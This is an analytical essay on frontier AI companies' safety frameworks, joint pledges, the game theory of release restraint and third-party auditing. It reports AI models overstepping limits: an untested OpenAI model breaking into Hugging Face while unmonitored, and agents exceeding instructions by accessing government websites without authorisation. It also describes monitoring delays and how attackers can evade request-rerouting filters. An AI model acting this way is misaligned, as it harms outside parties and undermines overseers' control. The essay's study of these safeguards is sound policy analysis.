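Publication lets outsiders examine a developer's reasoning, but often only after the model is in use. Anthropic promises a Risk Report covering its relevant models every three to six months. Between reports, it will publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. Because that period begins with the company's own judgement, an outsider would struggle to prove that the company had missed the deadline.

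Monitoring catches some of the problems that tests miss, but only if it is running. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, as its chief scientist explained in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A mistake in testing had therefore also disabled a later control, which is a serious weakness in a process meant to give several chances to catch a problem.

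OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity for every token (a small unit of text) and should raise an alert within 30 minutes. This takes about 20% more computing power. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was also training models without an internet connection and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The delay before an alert may matter more than the time needed to stop the model, because a fast agent can do a good deal of damage before anyone knows to stop it.

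OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents in September, along with a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Such reports are hard to interpret because a rising count may reflect better monitoring, more dangerous models or both.

### Three company frameworks compared

In its current policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it promises only to follow its own plans regardless of what rivals do. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. The table uses the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025.

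| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 and later additions | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; an exploratory approach to misalignment |
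| Thresholds | Four, mostly in words, with numbers for automated research | "High" if a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, "Critical" if it could open new ones | "Critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without safeguards |
| Required safeguards | For weapons, protections at least as strong as its existing set, called ASL-3; for sabotage and automated research, mainly monitoring, security research and reporting | At High, enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment; at Critical, during development too | Security matched to the level of ability, and a safety case before external launch |
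| Internal deployment | Risk Reports include internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research | Critical safeguards apply whatever the release plans; monitoring of the most capable models in training since August 2026 | A safety case for large-scale internal use at the advanced levels for automated AI research |

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though concerns about hacking drove the company's best-known release decision. Anthropic says the policy leaves out some risks it cares about. A model that hacks on its own initiative might be covered by the sabotage threshold, but one that helps criminals break into banks could stay below all four thresholds.

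Outsiders could hold Anthropic to the safeguards in its own plan, but not to those it recommends to developers. Where a model could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Security at that level should withstand most routine operations by leading state-backed hackers. In its plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 set, applied to more uses of the model.

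OpenAI's wording is better on internal use because it requires safeguards for a Critical model even if the company never intends to release it. That clause soon became relevant. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused work on Astra. Constantin reports that it also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant for deployment and put its largest training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes OpenAI shifting resources towards safety.

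OpenAI slowed down before it was sure that the model had crossed the framework's threshold, which may show that the framework worked. But the break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI a strong reason to slow down with or without a threshold. In response, OpenAI also decided to rewrite the framework, saying that most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. That may well be true, but a company that rewrites a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it should publish the old and new versions side by side, so that people can see whether the standard has dropped.

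The companies also differ from the law on what counts as severe harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above California's. OpenAI keeps a separate document for legal compliance, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Judging whether OpenAI has broken a promise therefore requires first checking which document contains it.

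### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026, on the day the company began using Claude Mythos Preview internally. In April Anthropic announced the model but withheld it from the public, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software.

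The danger was clear. A model that can find and exploit software flaws helps whoever uses it first, so defenders gain from a head start. But Version 3.4 of the policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, and its change log mentions none that Anthropic removed after February. Anthropic apparently held the model back on its own judgement, without a written rule that required it to. The decision is encouraging about the company's caution in April but less so about the framework, because outsiders could not have predicted it from the rules, and Anthropic could probably have decided the other way without breaking them.

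*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. If the model is mainly better at turning known flaws into attacks, defenders may benefit most from patching faster, and a head start helps only if they use it to install the patches.

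Restricting access works without anyone recognising a malicious request. Anthropic could choose the users, monitor their use and revoke their access, so this was the kind of small, reversible release Collingridge would have favoured. But the restriction depended on those users keeping their accounts secure, and it did nothing about risks inside Anthropic, where staff had already had the model for six weeks. It also denied the model to everyone else who might have used it for defence.

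On 9 June, about nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic was now mainly restricting which requests the model handled, rather than who could use it.

Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model can be better than refusing them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Fable 5 receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a classifier catches 98% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Fable 5 would still answer 20 malicious requests a day, and the classifier would flag about 100,000 innocent ones. Refusing all of these would anger many customers and give the company good reason to loosen the filter. With rerouting, most people would still get something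 useful, so the company could use a stricter filter.

Rerouting risky requests to a weaker model has its own problems. An attacker could split a job into pieces that each look harmless, or disguise it as routine maintenance. A security professional may get the weaker model just when the stronger one would help most. Rerouting is aimed at malicious users, so it offers little protection against a model that misbehaves during an innocent task.

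Whether it was right to release Fable 5 in June depends on how many attacks got through the filter, how many flaws defenders had fixed by then, and how soon a rival would have sold something similar. Few reported attacks over the summer would not have settled the question, since some attacks take months to discover. Before a future launch, Anthropic could set a threshold for cyberattacks and say how well the filter must perform, so that people can judge the decision against those standards instead of relying on the company's later explanation.

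### What the joint pledges ask before launch

Developers have also made promises together, usually at the invitation of a government. In July 2023, seven companies signed commitments at the White House, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights and to publish a report on each significant new model. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) extended similar terms to more companies that September. The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

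The 2023 promises about testing and reporting covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. This threshold was easier to apply than a general duty to be careful, but it excluded models that were slightly weaker overall and much better at one dangerous task.

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are the most demanding of the joint pledges. Each company promised to assess its models before deploying them, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish its framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Their strictest clause commits the companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it decides when the ban applies.

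On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is also titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", where "super intelligence" just means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking. Independent evaluators would assess the controls, and an independent board-level committee would review progress reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) notes that the accord leaves later legislation possible.

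The Dumfries House Principles followed in December, after King Charles III invited AI companies and others to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which works on UK-US relations, drafted them. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The ten principles commit them to "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI.

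| Pledge | What it asks before launch | Precise enough to break | Too loose to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Internal and outside attacks on new frontier models | **Yes:** use outside testers; publish a report on each significant new model | How hard the testers must try, and what result should stop a launch |
| Seoul, 2024 | Risk assessment, thresholds, and no launch if safeguards cannot keep risk below them | **Yes:** publish a framework by February 2025. **Partly:** the ban on launching, if the company's thresholds are clear | What makes a safeguard "adequate" |
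| White House accord, September 2026 | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment, with outside evaluation of controls | **Yes:** have an independent board-level committee. **Partly:** commission an outside evaluation | How much power oversight staff need |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | A human-centred approach to development | **No:** the central commitment sets no test or deadline | What counts as "human-centred" |

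The precise clauses mostly require a document, a committee or an outside tester. These requirements are useful, and it would be easy to catch a company that skipped them. But a developer could meet nearly all of them and still release a dangerous model, because only the 2024 Seoul pledge clearly ties the launch to the level of risk. That pledge is also stricter about launches than the 2026 accord, as Duball describes it, even though models are now far more capable.

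Loose promises are useful because a company can sign a general principle before anyone knows how to measure it, and employees can cite the principle when they argue for delay. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the September accord as "a start". That defence would be stronger if each new pledge added a test or a date that the last one lacked. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also promised shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call for AI Safety. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacked teeth. An engineer could at least demonstrate a shutdown mechanism in front of witnesses.

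Precise rules are of little use to the public if they are secret. In August 2026 the US government and leading developers agreed on a separate voluntary framework for frontier models, but the government kept the rules private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). There may be good security reasons to keep some details of weapons tests secret, but officials could publish the developers' duties and withhold the test questions. Unless the duties are published, only the government and the companies can tell whether a launch has broken them.

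## Does a promise to hold back survive competition?

If a developer keeps its promise to delay a dangerous model, a rival may sell a similar one anyway. The developer then loses customers, and the public may be hardly any safer. Both companies might be better off if both waited, but each has a reason to release first. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a small numerical example shows the incentives that work against a promise to wait.

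### The release game

Suppose developers A and B each have a powerful model with unfinished safeguards. Each decides whether to hold its model back or release it now, without knowing the other's choice. The invented payoffs below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting profit, reputation and any harm to the company itself.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
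| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 points by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Releasing is one point better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

Exchanging promises does not help if the game is played only once. Even if A fully believes that B will wait, A still gains a point by releasing.

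Real developers launch one model after another, so each can punish the other for releasing early. Suppose both hold back until one catches the other releasing early, after which both release early in every round. Let q be the probability that B catches an early release by A. Let d be the weight, between 0 and 1, that A puts on the next round relative to the current one. At d = 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now.

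A breach gains A one point immediately. If B catches it, A gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Those losses are worth 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on, which adds up to 2d/(1 − d). Since B catches the breach only with probability q, A does at least as well by holding back when:

1 ≤ q × 2d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 1 − d ≤ 2qd, and therefore:

d ≥ 1/(1 + 2q)

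If B always notices a breach (q = 1), d has to be at least 0.33, which even a fairly impatient company could meet. If B notices a quarter of breaches, d has to be at least 0.67, and if B notices one in twenty, at least 0.91. Everyone can see a public launch, so q is close to 1 for a promise not to launch. It is much lower for a promise to test thoroughly or to limit internal use, so competition should weaken those promises first.

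A developer's d also falls if the developer thinks the game may end soon. If A believes there is a 40% chance in each round that someone will gain a lead nobody can reverse, d can't exceed 0.6 however patient A is, and a promise that B can check only a quarter of the time will fail. This is a serious problem in AI, where companies expect models to speed up the research that produces the next models.

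Even a high d does not guarantee restraint. If A expects B to release in every round, A's best reply is to do the same, so mutual release is stable too. Restraint also requires each company to start out expecting the other to hold back.

An enforced fine needs less trust. If an enforcer detects a share q of breaches and charges F for each one, releasing costs qF on average. When B waits, A gets 4 − qF by releasing and 3 by waiting. When B releases, A gets 1 − qF by releasing and 0 by waiting. Holding back is better in both cases if qF is greater than 1, so the fine has to exceed 1/q, which is 1 point if detection is certain and 4 points if the enforcer catches a quarter of breaches. The fine works in a single round and whatever the rival does, but it should apply to both companies. If only A is subject to it, A waits, B releases, and A ends up with 0.

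### What the game leaves out

The game describes only what companies have reason to do. Its table includes no payoff for the people who would suffer from a bad launch, so two developers that both release get 1 each even if the result is a disaster for everyone else. If both wait, they might be delaying a medicine, and the table leaves out that harm too.

There are also more than two developers. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%. The leader can often survive a delay that would ruin a company in fifth place. Detection can also produce false accusations. A rule that ends cooperation for good after one breach would also end it after one false accusation, so a sensible rule would allow for some mistakes and would therefore deter less.

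The biggest question is whether the payoffs are right. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that competition can lead companies to invest too little in safety, but that companies and governments can change the terms of competition. They say cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other, gain more from cooperating together, lose less if a rival cheats, gain less from cheating, and suffer more if everyone cheats. Apart from trust, each of these corresponds to a number in the table. If customers disliked reckless launches enough to cut the payoff for releasing alone from 4 to 2.5, A would prefer to wait if it expected B to wait, but would still release if it expected B to release. A's choice would then depend on whether it trusted B to wait, whereas trust makes no difference in the original one-round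 game.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks something like this already happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "race to the top". In the table, restraint would have to attract staff and customers worth more than one point to outweigh the gain from releasing. Amodei calls the effect very strong but offers no measurements, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. The effect seems more likely to spread easily adopted practices than long delays.

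### Signals that cost something

A careless developer can say "we will wait" as easily as a careful one. A costly signal is an action that a careless developer would be unwilling to copy. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, apply the idea to AI and distinguish four kinds:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that is costly to abandon.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that the sender pays at the start and cannot recover.
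- **Instalment costs** are costs that the sender has to keep paying.
- **Reducible costs** start high, but the sender can earn some of them back, as when safety research later improves a product.

Tied hands and sunk costs affect the release game differently. A company that ties its hands in effect sets itself a fine for releasing early, and a large enough fine changes its later choice. A company that has spent $100 million on a secure laboratory still gains a point by releasing early. Its spending only gives a rival some evidence of how much it cares.

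One example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first. But outsiders can read a delay as a sign of restraint only if they know what the company gave up, and a company whose product isn't ready can present the delay as caution.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards to "keep risks below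 acceptable levels".

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which was narrow in 2023. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was racing ahead so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. This broader exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund point out that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

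On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In the same passage, the company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because it expected competition to make it too damaging to keep.

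In its announcement, Anthropic added three practical reasons:

1. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
2. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
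3. One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. RAND describes the top level of its security scale as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the commitment to pause in its policy and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. To its credit, it rejected this option as contrary to the policy's spirit.

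Williams and Freund also report the argument that if crossing a threshold triggers a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed it. This is a good argument against letting a developer judge its own thresholds. But an outside judge would also have solved the problem, and the company could have kept its promise.

The main argument is harder to assess. It's coherent, and the arithmetic above supports it. But any developer can make it at any time, including one that never meant to pause, so outsiders learn little from hearing it. Also, the 2024 clause already covered the case in which rivals raced ahead. Williams and Freund answer that using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot.

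Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its promise to pause was more binding than it was. Others hold that the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. It seems fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise than that it broke it, since it changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels. But the difference is small for anyone who had relied on the promise, because a promise to pause is useless if the company withdraws it when a pause becomes a real prospect.

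Williams and Freund started out negative about the change and became more positive. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return. A real pause would also have warned the world in a way that a report cannot. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". They also value the new Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's public list of nonbinding safety goals.

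Their preference for honesty is reasonable as a view about what Anthropic should have done in February 2026, but it also reflects poorly on the previous two and a half years. If well-informed observers thought all along that the company would not pause, its promise to hold back under competition was never credible.

Anthropic also seems to have suffered little for breaking its promise. Some people lost trust in the company, but its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Nobody knows what the figure would have been if Anthropic had kept the promise, but customers did not leave in large numbers.

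### Safeguards that follow a rival's

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

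These terms are better than Anthropic's 2024 footnote, mainly because OpenAI has to announce the change, but they still tie the standard to the least careful competitor. Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival launches a similar model with a filter that blocks 90%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 92% and remain more protective than the rival, but 8% of dangerous requests would then get through instead of 1%. The company could make the marginal-risk argument that attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model, and it might be right about that one decision. But the next developer could then compare its filter with two weak ones instead of one.

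Anthropic now requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of its directors, to approve the Risk Report if a decision to go ahead relies partly on marginal risk.

The starting point of such clauses matters as much as the conditions for leaving it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed weaker ones if rivals fell short. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Two developers that both followed the old rule would keep strong safeguards, because neither would give the other a reason to weaken them. If both followed the new rule and neither had a clear lead, each could keep its weaker safeguards while waiting for the other to move, without breaking its promise.

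Starting low protects a company from the 0 in the table, which it gets if it waits and the rival doesn't. Anthropic also promises some safeguards unconditionally, so its low standard still includes those. Even so, the old rule was better for reaching agreement, provided that companies intended to follow it.

### OpenAI pauses its training

OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer will sometimes accept a delay. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

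Eleven days later, OpenAI announced its two-week training pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in specifically. This claim is only partly convincing, because OpenAI's own announcement lists the break-in as one of two developments behind the added urgency.

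The restrictions went beyond the two weeks. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. On 18 August, it still had to move a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure systems. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

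Monitoring is a continuing expense, or what Imbrie, Daniels and Toner call an instalment cost. It adds an overhead of roughly 20% to the inference (running a model to produce output) that OpenAI monitors. It can also interrupt work. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

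All this probably hurt OpenAI in the market less than the word "pause" suggests. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra, at most five weeks after the first warning. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand was so heavy that the company stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. But some of the harm may have come later, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in August that the pause would affect more distant releases.

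OpenAI went further in late September, when it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version that was more persistent in completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Delaying a product that is nearly ready is a stronger signal than pausing training, because the lost sales are closer and more certain.

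刘 reports that some online commenters asked what evidence anyone outside OpenAI could use to check that the security work was done. Some suspected marketing, and one wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

OpenAI's finances make the marketing explanation less likely. Its revenue rose 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was above $11.5 billion, and some OpenAI shareholders wanted the company to catch up. Slowing down under that pressure was expensive, unless the paused runs were failing anyway. A pause in training can also free computers for paying customers, and OpenAI was short of computing capacity by September. There is no evidence that this was the motive, but an outsider can't easily rule it out.

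A written rule about pausing can survive competition for at least a few weeks if something has also alarmed the company. No one yet knows whether such a rule would hold for six months while a rival took the market.

### Waiting for everyone else

In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

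Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader gives up less by slowing down if everyone else slows down too, and the agreement may preserve its lead. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but support from companies trailing Anthropic would be better evidence for it than Anthropic's own support.

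Some of Anthropic's promises already depend on what its rivals do. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company will follow its own recommendations for the whole industry when it can be "confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor with more effective safeguards, if the evidence is strong and the cost comparable.

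The matching promise is more useful, because one careful company can trigger it. The broader promise depends on what "confident" and "relevant" mean. If "relevant" includes every company with a capable model, one secretive developer could keep the promise from taking effect. Confidence also requires a way to see what rivals are doing internally, which corresponds to a high q in the release game. Anthropic itself thinks it would be best for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety arguments.

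On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It had already called for common safety principles in *AI progress and recommendations*. The new proposal would set limits, which change over time, on how far AI exceeds people's abilities. It would also require developers to show, at each of a series of capability thresholds, that their safeguards are sufficient before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

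OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to help decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, while one that gives it 12.5% has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and the result is hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text and divides it into tokens the same way. It is less good at detecting danger, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore keep a model's perplexity above the limit and still build something that ought to trigger a check.

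*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis from the site ai-today.org, notes that OpenAI also specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass the monitoring check. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh for an initial proposal, since the companies would have to negotiate these details anyway. But for now the rule is too vague for any developer to break, so it is not yet a credible promise.

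Competition law may be a bigger obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new products could look like one. Good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

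The objection also has a political version. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies from competition. The concern is that the largest developers will write rules whose costs they can absorb and smaller rivals can't. A threshold high enough to cover only frontier models would reduce that problem, but it would not stop the leaders from using a joint pause to protect their positions.

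The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can help make a weapon is very different from fixing prices, and each company could still decide when to launch. An agreement that nobody launches before a certain date is much closer to what competition law forbids, but it is also the kind of agreement companies would need in the release game. Government participation, as at the White House in September, may make a prosecution less likely. But an official's informal approval does not exempt a private agreement from the Sherman Act, so a joint pause would be legally much safer if Congress authorised it.

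## How outsiders can check a developer's claims

A developer has more reason to keep a burdensome promise if somebody would notice a breach, but most of what the public knows about a frontier model comes from the company that sells it. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true or a commitment has been kept. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from evaluation, which measures what a model or a company is like. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model can write malware, while verification would check whether the developer ran its own malware test before launch, with the settings it reported.

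### Five levels of verification

Suppose a developer makes three claims about a new model:

- The filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests.
- Even with the filter off, the model can't help a novice make a biological weapon.
- The company finished its safety tests before employees used the model for ordinary work.

How much of this outsiders can check depends on what the developer lets them see.

| Level | What outsiders get | What they could catch | What they would probably miss |
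|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own report | A system card or similar document | Contradictions, and promised tests that the report leaves out | Any false number that fits the rest of the report |
| A report with evidence attached | Test questions, transcripts and raw scores | Wrong sums, weak methods, and conclusions that go beyond the data | Invented evidence, or bad results that the developer left out |
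| Tests through the public product | The same access as a customer | A filter that blocks 94% of requests instead of 99% | What the model can do with the filter off |
| Tests with deeper access | Several versions of the model, with the filter off | A dangerous ability that the developer overlooked | Employees who used the model too early |
| A full audit | Logs, records of decisions and computer use, and interviews with staff | Late tests, undisclosed internal models and overruled safety staff | A well-organised fraud, or a danger nobody knows how to test for |

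Public testing is enough to refute the claim about the filter. A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests would let through about ten in 1,000, so if outsiders send 1,000 and get 60 answers, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The developer could reply that it had measured a different kind of request, so it should say in advance which kind it means. Customers can't check the claim about biological weapons, because they can't turn the filter off. Establishing when employees began to use the model takes records or witnesses, because no test of the model can show it.

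Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system. They can test several versions, switch off the filters and read some internal documents. At the next level, they spend months, interview staff, rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. Auditors at these two levels can find mistakes but are less likely to find deliberate deception. The top two levels are meant to rule out deception through years of access to nearly everything. They are not yet feasible, so even a good audit today relies partly on the company's honesty.

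An accurate audit of one system can also give a wrong picture of the company. The auditor may test the flagship product while a riskier research model runs inside the firm, or the developer may relax a filter soon after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. This seems essential for products that change every few weeks. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, so it is unsurprising that they favour more of both.

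### The Gujarat audit experiment

Deep access is wasted if the auditor wants to please the company. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how to prevent this. It reports a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

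Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The low price suggested that many auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random and changed four things for them:

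1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings would be rechecked.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors closest to the rechecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

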